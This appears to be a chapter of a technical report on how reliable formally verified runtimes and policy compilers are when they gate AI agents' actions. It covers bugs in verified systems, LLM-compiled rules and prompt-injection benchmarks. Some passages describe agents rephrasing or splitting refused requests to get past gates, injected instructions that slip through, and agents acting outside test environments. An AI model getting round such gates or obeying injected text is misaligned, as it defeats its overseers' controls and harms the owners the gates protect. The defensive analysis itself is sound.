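Fonseca's team looked for bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs and found 16. The systems were IronFleet, written mostly in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written mostly in Coq. All three keep copies of data consistent across several machines, and they ranged from 20,000 to 54,000 lines. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the running servers with network and disk faults, and checked whether bugs in one system, or in comparable unverified systems, also existed in the others.

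| Where the bug was | Bugs | Typical failed assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between verified software and the outside world | 11 | The network delivers each message once; a write to disk either finishes or never starts |
| Verification tools | 3 | A prover that crashes will look different from one that succeeds |
| Specifications | 2 | The written property includes everything that users expect |
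| The verified protocols themselves | 0 | |

The interface code, which corresponds to a runtime's adapters, made up only a few hundred lines or so in each system, a tiny part of the trusted base, but it accounted for most of the bugs. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. That is often the safe way for a payments gate to fail, since a stopped gate releases no money. Others were worse. Verdi's recovery code deleted its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A payments runtime with the same fault could lose its record that Harbour Print had already received 470 dollars on Tuesday and allow another 500.

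Two bugs together caused IronFleet's build tool to accept any program as verified, including one that asserted something false. IronFleet's package contained incompatible libraries, which made the prover crash. The build tool read Dafny's summary line, which reported no errors, and stopped before it reached the line about the crash. Both bugs were in the code around the prover.

One specification bug concerned repeated requests. IronFleet's code made sure that each request took effect only once, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. The omission could still matter to users, for example if a repeated request paid a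 supplier twice.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search, looked specifically for protocol bugs, and found none. In the issue trackers of four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems are bigger and have far more users. The study also covered only three verified systems, all research prototypes. It excluded the operating system, the hardware and the verifiers' cores, so finding no bugs there means little. Two of the three systems had faulty interface code. Three systems are too few to yield a probability, but the result makes 0.99 per adapter seem generous for code that has to deal with networks and disks.

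Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had earlier found a similar pattern by a different method. Their program, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and suspected any compiler whose version gave a different result from the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

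One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in the front end, the part that first reads the C program, which was outside the proof at the time. Two more came from CompCert's formal model of a processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in one field of an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the oversized number. In the middle end, which rearranges programs to make them faster, Csmith found 49 bugs in the compiler GCC and 75 in LLVM, but none in CompCert after about six years of processor time.

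Csmith's failure to find middle-end bugs in CompCert is strong evidence, because Yang and colleagues designed it to stress that part of a compiler. For the same reason, the six front-end bugs are probably an undercount. Csmith also left out floating-point numbers, strings and recursion, among other features, and the researchers put most of their effort into GCC and LLVM, so the bug totals can't be used to rank the compilers.

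"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports no case of two unrelated compilers giving the same wrong output, and suggests that this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. This is encouraging for using one tool to check another, but less reassuring about forty adapters that one team wrote from one template.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent counterparts examine tools and specifications more than whole deployed systems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reviews work that applied random testing to verification software. Testing with Csmith led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. Several groups, including Donaldson's, have applied random testing to Dafny's verifier and compiler. His team also found errors in major commercial tools that check whether a hardware design matches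 its description in C. Companies rely on these tools when they approve designs for manufacture, and some of the errors let a tool "prove" a false equivalence.

Donaldson adds that he is not entirely convinced that bugs in such tools pose much danger in practice. His doubt fits the point about matching mistakes, since a verifier bug does harm only when it hides an error in someone's code. A random test that exposes the bug doesn't show that anyone's code contains such an error.

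*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents build verified checkers for the answers of automatic solvers. It reports failures in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs that turns a question about a program into a question in logic and passes it to a solver. Bugs in Verus's front end produced the wrong logical question. The solver answered that question correctly, and the independent checker correctly confirmed the answer. The error went undetected because no later step compared the logical question with the original program. Independent reviewers also found mistakes in specifications and trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed. The paper reports individual cases and makes no claim about how often such mistakes happen.

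The most relevant result for an agent runtime comes from Moon and Varshney's test of their own pipeline. The pipeline fills in a template for safety properties, and they tried it on a second agent whose data did not fit the template. When the language model that drafted the specification could also read the agent's code, it left the unsuitable field blank, so the safety property applied to a list that was always empty. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of the pipeline's quality checks, although nothing was monitoring the agent's real effects. A payments system would have the same flaw if it proved that listed transfers never exceed 500 dollars but never added a transfer to the list.

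*MutDafny* (2025) looks for such gaps with a method similar to the seven-line experiment on IronFleet. It makes small changes to a Dafny program and checks whether the altered program still satisfies the specification. If it does, the specification may be too weak to distinguish the two programs. The evaluation covered 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs. *MutDafny* cites the 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar as confirmation that flawed specifications allow incorrect programs to pass verification, but only two of those bugs were in specifications.

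### Agents that search

A fault does no harm until a request triggers it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fault in the bank adapter affects one payment in 10,000. An assistant that makes 20 ordinary payments a day has about a 52% chance of triggering it within a year, assuming each payment is a random draw from ordinary business.

After a refusal, an agent's requests are no longer typical of its ordinary work. It may rephrase the refused request, split it, or look for another tool that seems to do the same thing. If one in 100 of these requests would trigger the fault, 50 attempts have about a 40% chance of triggering it at least once, and an agent can make 50 attempts in an afternoon. This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile and doesn't know the fault exists.

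Csmith's unusual inputs exposed crashes and wrong code in each commercial compiler it tested within a few hours, although these were popular products from strong teams. Adding 10,000 of its programs to GCC's own test suite raised the share of GCC's code that the tests ran by less than half a percentage point. The remaining bugs were therefore mostly in code that the ordinary tests already ran, and appeared only under combinations the tests had not tried.

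More purposeful searches also find many bugs. *Specula* (2026) automatically writes formal models of concurrent and distributed software, then explores them for bad states. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Its developers reported 89, and maintainers had confirmed 68 when the paper came out. Unlike an agent that pays invoices, however, Specula is designed to find bugs.

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had acted outside their test environments. These reports are evidence about agents, but they do not measure how often a verified runtime would fail.

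A more capable model also meets fewer faults by accident, because it misreads fewer invoices and sends fewer malformed requests. Whether this outweighs its extra attempts to get around refusals probably depends on how often the gate refuses something the agent needs. If a cap rarely interferes, the stronger model could well be safer. If the gate is strict and the agent has been told to get the job done, the extra attempts may outweigh the extra accuracy.

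### A fault rarely affects every action

One objection to the argument is that it treats any fault as a failure of the whole system. The owner's cap depends on only three adapters, those for the directory, the clock and the bank. If the adapter for the office calendar gets time zones wrong, Harbour Print still receives at most 500 dollars a day. With three adapters instead of forty, the invented figures give 0.92 instead of 0.63. Calculating the figure separately for each rule is therefore more sensible, and a company may find that its most important rules depend on the fewest parts.

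*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes attacks on an autonomous helicopter before and after engineers rebuilt its software on the verified seL4 kernel. In 2013, professional testers took over the original version so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. In 2017, the rebuilt helicopter flew while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight.

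The shorter list of parts is justified only if something prevents the other parts from interfering. On the helicopter, seL4 does this, with a proof. If all forty adapters run in one process with one set of passwords, a fault in the calendar adapter may still reach the bank. Zou and colleagues observe that in today's agent software, the failure of one component often breaks the assumptions of others. Their proposed system protects identity, input, memory and execution separately so that one protection can fail without the rest, but this is a design goal that they support by analysis.

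No one knows which actions an undiscovered fault affects, so the company can't suspend the guarantee for those actions and keep it for the others. A fault in a shared part, such as the code compiler, may affect any rule.

### Compared with trusting the model

A second objection is that even an imperfect trusted base is better than relying on the model. People can read and test a few thousand lines of code, and the code stays the same until somebody changes it. Nobody can yet read and test a large language model in the same way.

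The size of the trusted base matters, and designers can reduce it. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that checks whether compiled programs obey a security policy. Outsiders do the complicated analysis, and a small trusted program checks their results. For one policy, the policy-specific code was 72% smaller than in an earlier verifier. But the design also added assumptions that a count of lines of code doesn't include. It relies on secure hardware, a blockchain, and enough honest and competent people searching for bugs in return for rewards.

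The objection is right but incomplete. A gate in front of a model can only remove actions, so a faulty gate lets through a forbidden action only if the model proposes one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proposing a forbidden payment in a given year, the runtime has a 37% chance of containing a fault, and any fault would let the payment through. If the two chances are independent, the chance that a forbidden payment goes through that year is under 4%.

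The comparison changes if the company gives the assistant more freedom because of the proof. If the extra freedom triples the chance of a forbidden proposal, the combined figure is 11%, slightly worse than the model alone in its old, narrower job. This is realistic, since Zou and colleagues present broader permissions as a main benefit of strong enforcement. The company might still be right to grant the extra freedom, but it should include the added risk when it works out how much the proof has helped.

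### What stands behind the runtime

In most sensible deployments, other safeguards catch some errors in the trusted base. Companies reconcile their accounts, banks set their own limits, and the sandbox that Moon and Varshney recommend restricts what a program can reach on its machine.

A safeguard helps only against errors it can detect. Suppose the gate approves a payment of 12,000 cents to Harbour Print, but a faulty bank adapter instructs the bank to send 12,000 dollars. A sandbox would allow this, because a permitted program is contacting a permitted address. A daily limit of 2,000 dollars at the bank would stop the payment, because the bank checks the amount it is about to move. Monthly reconciliation would also reveal the error, but only after the money had gone.

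If the bank's limit stopped nine out of ten payments that the runtime wrongly released, it would cut the earlier figure of just under 4% to under 0.4%. This again assumes that the failures are unrelated, and a limit copied from the same faulty table would add much less protection. A later part can catch an earlier error, as CompCert's assembler did, but it can also hide one, as IronFleet's build tool did when it reported a crash as a success.

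The helicopter's engineers had a proof about the kernel and an architecture that isolated the dangerous parts. The Federal Aviation Administration still required a safety pilot on board for the test flight. The flight went as planned, and the pilot never had to touch the controls.

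## The policy compiler: from a written rule to a check that runs

In the invented figures for the payments runtime, the policy compiler has a 99.9% chance of being right, the highest of any part. That is reasonable if the compiler starts from a formal rule, but far too high if a language model first has to translate the owner's English sentence, as in several systems from 2026.

### What a correct compiler would guarantee

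A rule allows some sequences of actions and forbids the rest. Write *Allowed(P)* for the sequences that a source rule *P* allows, and *Passed(C)* for the sequences that a compiled check *C* lets through. A policy compiler is correct if, for every rule *P* it accepts, the check *C* it produces satisfies

*Passed(C) = Allowed(P)*

If *Passed(C)* contains extra sequences, the gate is not sound for the source rule. If it lacks some, the gate is not transparent.

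The runtime's theorem is only about *C*. It shows that the runtime releases nothing outside *Passed(C)*, and it would hold for any other check in *C*'s place. The owner cares about *Allowed(P)*, so they also need the equation to conclude that the runtime releases nothing outside *Allowed(P)*.

### Valid programs for the wrong rule

Suppose the compiler turns the owner's daily cap into one counter for each bank account instead of one for each recipient. Harbour Print has two accounts. On Tuesday the assistant pays 350 dollars into one and 400 into the other. Both counters stay under the limit, but Harbour Print has received 750 dollars.

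The counters may also belong to the right recipient but reset at midnight Coordinated Universal Time, which in summer is eight in the evening at the company's New York office. The assistant can then pay Harbour Print 500 dollars at seven on Tuesday evening and another 500 at nine, which is too much for one day. On Wednesday the gate wrongly blocks every payment to Harbour Print until eight in the evening, because the nine o'clock payment has used up that counter.

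The earlier proof about the cap still goes through for both programs, since no counter ever exceeds 500. Each program is a correct compilation of some rule, such as "no bank account may receive more than 500 dollars per UTC day", and testers who compare the counters with that rule will find nothing wrong. They have to compare the program with the owner's rule, and the owner's sentence doesn't mention time zones. A formal restatement could define Day as the office's calendar day, and then the UTC version would be provably wrong. (Whether two accounts make one Recipient is a question for the ontology.)

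### Sources without a formal meaning

The proof about the C compiler CompCert relies on formal definitions of both C and the processor's instructions. The configuration files that set up most AI agents have no such definition. Liu developed a typed calculus for agents, with machine-checked proofs, and a compiler that turns configuration files into terms of the calculus. A file of type `react`, for example, becomes a loop that runs at most `maxSteps` times, as set in the file, with a branch for each tool. The proofs cover the terms but not the translation. Six incompatible frameworks define what the files mean through documentation and the behaviour of their software, so a proof of the translation would have no formal definition of the source to compare the terms with.

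Liu therefore claims only "adequacy", meaning that each case of the translation follows the informal documentation, and supports this with 125 tests, all of which passed. The tests are weaker support than they appear, because Liu describes them inconsistently. In one place they run the compiler on real configurations, and in another they build terms of the calculus and execute them, which would test the calculus's interpreter more than the translation.

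The files are also often incomplete. Liu ran a checker over 835 agent configurations from GitHub and found that 94.1% lacked something the calculus needs, such as a model, a prompt or a way to stop. In a sample of 50 such errors, 27 were real omissions. In the other 23, Python code or an environment variable supplied the missing part, so a compiler that reads only the configuration file cannot determine what those agents do.

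Written instructions leave out even more. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. It found 1,127 policies whose effects a computer system could in principle observe. Only 26.4% named every command and path they covered, while 64.2% required knowledge of the project and the rest depended on the current task. A machine can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, until whoever translates it decides which command runs the tests. The compiled rule therefore contains decisions that the source does not.

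### How often a language model gets the rules wrong

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured what goes wrong when a language model turns a written policy into rules that software enforces literally. Each rule specifies a condition, the tools it guards and the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks the guarded tools while its condition is true, and a precondition blocks them until its condition becomes true. When a fact is missing, a precondition therefore blocks the call, while a prohibition lets it through.

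Before compilation, a person writes the list of available conditions, the code that evaluates them, and two tables showing which tools can clear each condition and which arguments it reads. The compiler then works in four passes. It first splits the policy into clauses. A language model with 26 billion parameters then proposes rules for each clause in five runs, choosing from the list of conditions. Next, an ordinary program checks every proposed rule against the tools' published descriptions and the two tables, and discards any rule that appeared in fewer than three of the five runs. The last pass writes out the surviving rules with a log of every repair and rejection.

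The model may write only conditions for blocking a call. In an earlier version it phrased rules freely, and some came out reversed, blocking calls the policy permitted.

The main tests used the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations that comes with written policies.

| What happened to the candidates | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the model proposed | 79 | 53 |
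| Rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation required for merely looking something up (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition (rejected) | 5 | 0 |
| Rule guards all tools and cannot be narrowed (rejected) | 11 | 2 |
| All structural defects | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
| Too few votes | 3 | 1 |
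| Rules in force, after merging duplicates | 10 | 5 |

The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two lookup tools that identify customers. Under that rule, the agent could never have identified a customer, so every tool would have stayed blocked.

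To test the effect of the checks, Yu and colleagues fixed a separate set of candidates, 69 for the airline and 46 for retail, and compiled it repeatedly with different checks switched off. With all the checks on, the compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function. With none, it produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not.

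Most of these defects get noticed because the gate refuses everything, but the same kind of defect can also go unnoticed. Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which documents and messages contain instructions meant to divert the agent. In their gate for AgentDojo, a prohibition never applies if it depends on a missing argument. In the workplace-chat part, one rule depended on a `recipient` argument that some of the tools it guarded did not have, and the agent carried out the injected action in 15 of 105 attacked runs. An added check replaced the rule's condition with a broader one, which reduced this to zero.

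The last test before deployment replays the compiled rules over old transcripts of the agent working without a gate. For each pair of rule and tool, it counts how many calls the rule would have refused in conversations that ended well. One telecom policy told agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler instead banned payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is when they are needed. This rule passed every structural check, but in replay it refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests. The same condition refused none of 44 calls to the tool that restores a phone line, so the sensible repair was to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the line restoration tool.

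The replay flags a pair at 90% refusals, and no pair in the airline or retail rules reached that level. The replay can only find rules that are too strict, because a rule that never applies refuses nothing and gets a perfect score.

### What the compiled rules missed and what they cost

To measure violations, Yu and colleagues wrote reference rules by hand, 16 for the airline tasks and 11 for retail, and counted the share of data-changing calls that broke at least one. With the gate, that share fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline drop partly reflects less activity, since the agent made 116 such calls with the gate and 353 without it. The share of airline tasks it completed still rose, from 39.2% to 47.6%. That gain could be chance, but the gain in tasks it completed two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant. Retail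 task completion did not change significantly.

Of the 40 violations that remained under the retail rules, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. The compiler produced candidate rules from only 8 of the policy's 12 sections. The runtime does not enforce a clause that the compiler skips, and its proof, if it had one, would still hold despite the missing rule.

The compiler also produced different rules for the same policy from one run to the next. A travel policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had asked for one with that title and those participants. In one run, the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, and one injected calendar event got through. In another run, the same model compiled the policy into the stricter rule.

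The rules also stopped useful work. These are the results on AgentDojo, where the last two columns are for runs with no attack:

| Assistant's job | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | With the gate | Tasks completed without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
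| Email and files | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The loss ranges from 5 percentage points in travel to 76 in workplace chat. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the rules allowing an action only on a target the user has named. In banking, the user has usually named the recipient, or the account has paid that recipient before. In workplace chat, an assistant is often supposed to follow a link it has just read, and the rule cannot distinguish that link from one an attacker planted. The repair that blocked the 15 chat attacks also cut completed tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

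The AgentDojo results call for some caution. The benchmark has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and they designed parts of the compiler with three of the four suites in view. They have published every rule they enforced, but not the compiler or the code that evaluates the conditions.

### Evidence for other translations

Other systems translate rules into languages with a precise meaning. This allows more checking after the translation but doesn't establish that the translation was right. PCAS, now called FORGE, uses Datalog, a logic language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. According to Yu and colleagues, a language model translates the policy document and people review the result, alongside checks that it covers the source clauses and follows from them. Since Datalog fixes exactly what follows from a set of rules, programs can also search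 the policy for contradictions and redundant rules. FORGE raised the success rate on six selected customer-service tasks from 52 of 90 attempts to 88 of 90. Those figures measure the whole system, and its developers don't report how often the translation went wrong.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which is designed for financial firms. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from Harmonic, translates English policies into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, the runtime turns the proposal into a mathematical statement and releases the trade only if Lean can verify that it satisfies the policy.

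Rashie argues that Lean's error messages make the translation reliable, because Aristotle corrects its work until Lean accepts it. This works well for mathematics, where Aristotle has to prove a given statement and a confused argument fails. But a policy is a definition, and Lean accepts any well-formed definition. One of Rashie's examples is a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Lean would accept a version that uses the capital at the start of the day and a version that uses what is left at the moment of the trade, although these are different rules.

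Rashie says that the result is correct only relative to the formal statement, and calls the translation the system's main vulnerability. To reduce this risk, Rashie proposes a fixed table that links each financial term to one Lean symbol, so that two phrasings of the same idea cannot become different symbols. Rashie also plans a trial comparing Lean's verdicts on logged actions with those of compliance staff, which would give a first error rate. No such rate exists yet, so the paper's claim of "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" is premature.

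When the source rule is formal, it is at least possible to state what it means for a check to match it. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) starts from formal ontologies for chemistry. A language model reads an ontology and writes Python tools, and an agent that extracts data from scientific papers can create records only through those tools. The ontology's axioms become hard checks, for example on which kinds of thing a relation may connect. Its English comments become guidance in prompts and tool descriptions, which the agent can ignore.

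Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers about one family of chemical compounds. It scored 0.826 on a scale that combines the share of extracted facts that were right with the share of real facts it found. When they switched off the tools' error messages and checks, the agent's records of synthesis steps became much less complete. These results show that the checks help, but not that the generated code enforces every axiom, because a missing check affects the score only if the agent makes the corresponding mistake.

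### Whether the compiler can stay outside the trusted base

Zheng and colleagues put ActPlane's policy compiler outside the trusted base. ActPlane enforces rules inside the Linux kernel, where it can also catch actions an agent performs indirectly, for instance through a script it wrote earlier. The user or platform operator loads some rules before the agent starts, and the agent may add its own later. The trusted base is the kernel enforcement engine and the rules from the user or operator. Zheng and colleagues argue that a compiler bug can weaken only the agent's own rules.

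The argument is sound for the agent's own rules. If the gate releases an action only when every rule allows it, then after a check *D* is added to an existing check *C*, the sequences that pass are those in both *Passed(C)* and *Passed(D)*. All of these are in *Passed(C)*, whatever *D* is. A badly compiled *D* may block too much or nothing at all, but it cannot make the gate release an action that *C* forbids.

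The argument also requires that rules cannot affect each other's data. One ActPlane rule stops the agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last change. If a new rule could write the record that the tests have passed, it would loosen the old rule without editing it. ActPlane's kernel therefore rejects any addition that would change an inherited rule or create a label that satisfies an inherited exception. The payments runtime would need the same protection if the assistant could add its own caps, since a rule that could reset the counters would defeat the owner's cap.

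The compiler is still trusted for rules from higher authority, because it also turns those rules into the tables that the kernel reads. If it drops a line from the owner's rule, the kernel will protect an incorrect table, and preventing the agent from changing that table doesn't fix the error. The trusted base that Zheng and colleagues describe includes the "higher-authority policy", which must mean the compiled tables as well as the text. The compiler can leave the trusted base only if something else confirms that the tables match the text.

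A proof can confirm that a compiled rule matches its source, as with the seL4 developers' code generator. If the policy language has a formal meaning, the compiler can supply this proof with the rule, and a compiler bug then leads to a rejected proof instead of a wrong rule. If the source is English, a person has to confirm the match, and that person's judgment replaces the compiler in the trusted base. This is an improvement only if the compiled rule is easier to judge than the compiler.

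ActPlane's own tests show that somebody should check whether compiled rules match the written policies. A language model translated 607 English policies into ActPlane's language, and all of them compiled, 605 on the first attempt. Zheng and colleagues then tested 38 of the rules on 190 recorded scenarios. The rules detected 77.2% of violations and wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 compliant scenarios, 17 of them because a rule was too broad. The model then revised the rules once, using feedback on what it had missed, and the revised rules correctly handled 26 of the 28 violations that the originals had handled wrongly. The feedback came from these same scenarios, so the improvement on new ones could be smaller.

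Zheng and colleagues take the rule about tests and commits from a real project. Its translation is reasonable but incomplete. The translated rule requires a successful test run since the last change to a Go source file, so if the agent changes a data file that the tests read, the old test result still counts.

### Ways to check a compiled policy

Static checks like those in *NOMOS* run in milliseconds. Its gate repeats most of them whenever it loads a file of rules, wherever the file came from. This caught a rule, written by a more powerful commercial model, that would have blocked all 14 airline tools forever. The checks examine rules mostly one at a time, so they can pass two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. They also cannot detect a rule that works but means the wrong thing, so both faulty versions of the payment cap would pass.

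People can catch some of these errors if a program translates the compiled rule back into English. The payments gate's rule might become "No bank account may receive more than 500 dollars between midnight and midnight UTC", and its owner would probably object. The translator must not see the original sentence, or it may simply repeat it. A fixed template is safer than a language model for the same reason. Reading the rule alongside its source sentence is a weaker method. One airline rule in *NOMOS* pairs the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" with a condition called `cabin_is_basic_economy`, which looks right. But the rule guards a tool that also changes cabins, and the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. Concrete cases are harder to misread, for example "The gate allows 350 dollars to one Harbour Print account and 400 to the other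 on the same day".

Engineers can generate such cases automatically if two teams translate the same rule independently and a program searches for a sequence on which the two versions disagree. Suppose one version of the cap counts by recipient and the other by account. Two payments of 300 dollars to different accounts of one supplier will then produce different results. The search won't find a mistake that both teams made, such as using UTC days.

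The basic economy rule is an example of this. Yu and colleagues compared the compiled airline rules with their hand-written reference set on the calls an unguarded agent had made. The reference rules also refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused. Both sets made the error of blocking every change to basic economy bookings, so the comparison did not reveal it. A language model that read the full policy correctly objected to three refusals under this rule, but accepted a fourth false refusal because it misread the clause and made the same error. The model was useful here because it did not repeat the rules' error every time, though in another audit it was wrong on the facts in 30 of 77 disagreements.

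Having copies of one model vote is a weaker form of the same test, because if the model consistently misreads a clause, all five votes will be wrong. Different models can share a weakness too. The commercial model and the smaller one each attached the airline's insurance clause to a tool that lacked the argument the clause needed, though the tools were different.

The strongest method is to prove a property of the compiled policy that somebody stated without looking at the compiler's output. For the payments gate, the property should be about payments, not counters: for every recipient and every calendar day at the office, the released transfers total at most 500 dollars. The proof fails for the gate with one counter per account, because two counters of 500 dollars allow 1,000, and it also fails for the UTC version. VeriGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, uses this method, checking each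 generated policy function against a formal contract and sending the counterexamples back to the model until the proof succeeds. Proving properties of the whole policy language is also useful. Rashie reports that Amazon's engineers have proved in Lean that in Cedar, the company's language for access rules, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, whatever order the program evaluates them in.

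For a single cap, the property is almost the whole rule. For a policy of 45 rules, like the one Sankar and colleagues wrote for their customer-service agents, a company would probably state only the few properties whose breach would cost the most. A gate that blocked every payment would satisfy a limit on total payments, so each property also needs at least one sequence that the gate must allow. For the cap, that sequence could be payments of 350 dollars and then 120 dollars to Harbour Print on the same Tuesday.

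## The code compiler: from a verified program to the program that runs

Suppose the policy compiler has produced the right counters and comparison, and a proof confirms that the gate's source code keeps to the owner's cap. But the processor runs the code compiler's output, which hardly anyone reads.

Agent runtimes often rely on several translations in a row. Lean turns a program into C, and an ordinary C compiler turns the C into machine instructions. Dafny turned Moon and Varshney's verified layer into Python, which an interpreter ran. If one of these steps changed the gate's test from *spent + a ≤ 500* to *spent ≤ 500*, the proof about the source would still be valid, but an assistant that had already paid Harbour Print 350 dollars on Tuesday could send it any amount in one more transfer.

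### Semantic preservation

Whether a compiler is correct depends on what programs in both languages mean, and the usual approach is to describe a program by its possible behaviours. A behaviour is the sequence of observable events in one run, such as messages to the bank, together with how the run ends. Write *B(S)* for the behaviours of a source program *S* and *B(C)* for those of its compiled version *C*. The compiler preserves semantics if, for every program it compiles,

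*B(C) ⊆ B(S)*

The condition is inclusion rather than equality because a language like C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as which operand of a sum to evaluate first.

Let *Good* be the set of behaviours in which no recipient gets more than 500 dollars a day. The gate's proof establishes *B(S) ⊆ Good*. If the compiler preserves semantics, then *B(C) ⊆ B(S) ⊆ Good*, so the machine code also stays within the cap. This is refinement again, with the source program as the abstract model.

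Compilation is only guaranteed to preserve properties of observable events. Suppose the gate overwrites the bank password in memory after using it. If the program never reads that memory again, the overwrite has no observable effect, so a compiler that preserves semantics may delete it.

### CompCert's theorem and what it leaves trusted

CompCert, the verified C compiler in which random testing found no middle-end bugs, has the best-known theorem of this kind. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, state it in words: if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour. In symbols,

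*Comp(S) = C* and *S* has no undefined behaviour ⟹ *B(C) ⊆ B(S)*

CompCert may therefore refuse to compile a program, which is harmless, since a gate that doesn't compile releases no payments. The theorem's other condition is that the C program has no undefined behaviour, the C standard's term for operations after which anything may happen, such as reading past the end of an array. If the gate has a table of 1,000 counters and reads entry 1,001, the theorem doesn't cover what happens next. Somebody has to prove separately that the program has no undefined behaviour.

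*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes control software for nuclear plants that is compiled with CompCert. Rocq rechecks CompCert's correctness proof every time somebody builds the compiler from source, and the platform's developers strictly avoid the language extensions that the proof doesn't cover.

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports Ramana Kumar's division of trusted parts into formal models, components without a formal model, and tools that check proofs. CompCert depends on all three. Its models describe the C language and the processor's instructions. Its components without a model include the steps that first read the C text, the code that prints the assembly, and the assembler and linker, which other people supply. Its proof tools include Rocq's kernel. CompCert is written mostly in Rocq, so its users also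 have to trust the program that translates Rocq into OCaml and the OCaml compiler.

Monniaux and Boulmé went through the recorded faults in these parts, both in CompCert and in CompCert-KVX, a version for an additional processor:

| Trusted part | Assumption that failed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the C text | A name refers to the variable that the C standard prescribes | An array of 3 bytes where the standard requires 4 |
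| Code that expands a memory copy into instructions | Its test for operands that share a register is right | Wrong machine code on four processor families, without a warning |
| Printing of instructions (CompCert-KVX) | The printed name matches the instruction | "And" in place of "not-and" |
| Model of a special load instruction (CompCert-KVX) | Loading from an invalid address returns zero | The proofs succeeded on a false premise |
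| Lists of the registers that built-in operations overwrite | The lists are complete | Apparently no wrong code so far |

The incomplete register lists caused no errors because CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the missing registers. But someone could have added a new optimisation, proved it correct against those lists, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code even though every proof still checked.

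*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), which adds optimisations to CompCert, lists another trusted item, the conventions by which functions pass values to each other. CompCert's conventions have to match those of whichever other compiler built the system's libraries. The payments gate would call such a library whenever it contacts the bank.

Monniaux and Boulmé worry less about the proof tools. Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, but they consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would hit one by accident without inspection or testing catching it. They know of no fault in the translation to OCaml that made CompCert produce wrong code. They say CompCert may be the only major project that uses this translator, so the translator has had little testing elsewhere.

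### A compiler that compiles itself inside a proof

CakeML, a compiler for a language in the same family as OCaml, removes those last two translations from the chain. Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens published it in 2014. Its developers work in the proof assistant HOL4 and proceed as follows:

1. They write the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4's logic and prove that it preserves semantics.
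2. A tool turns this function into CakeML source code and proves that the source code computes the function.
3. HOL4 evaluates the compiler function on that source code, inside the logic. This produces a string of bytes and a theorem that the compiler function maps this source code to exactly these bytes.
4. The theorem from step 1 now applies to the compiler's own source code. It follows that the bytes, when a processor runs them, compute the compiler function.

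CakeML's theorem is about the compiler's executable, whereas CompCert's is about a definition in Rocq from which other tools build the executable. CakeML also produces machine code directly, so it doesn't need a separate assembler. Its users still trust HOL4, the models of the processors, the code that connects programs to the operating system, and the hardware.

Monniaux and Boulmé aren't convinced that generating machine code directly is always safer than going through OCaml. Models of instructions and connections to outside code are hard to get right, and extensive use exposes their mistakes. OCaml's code generator has been used far more than one that serves a few verified projects. The objection is fair, because a proof about a processor model can't show that the model is wrong.

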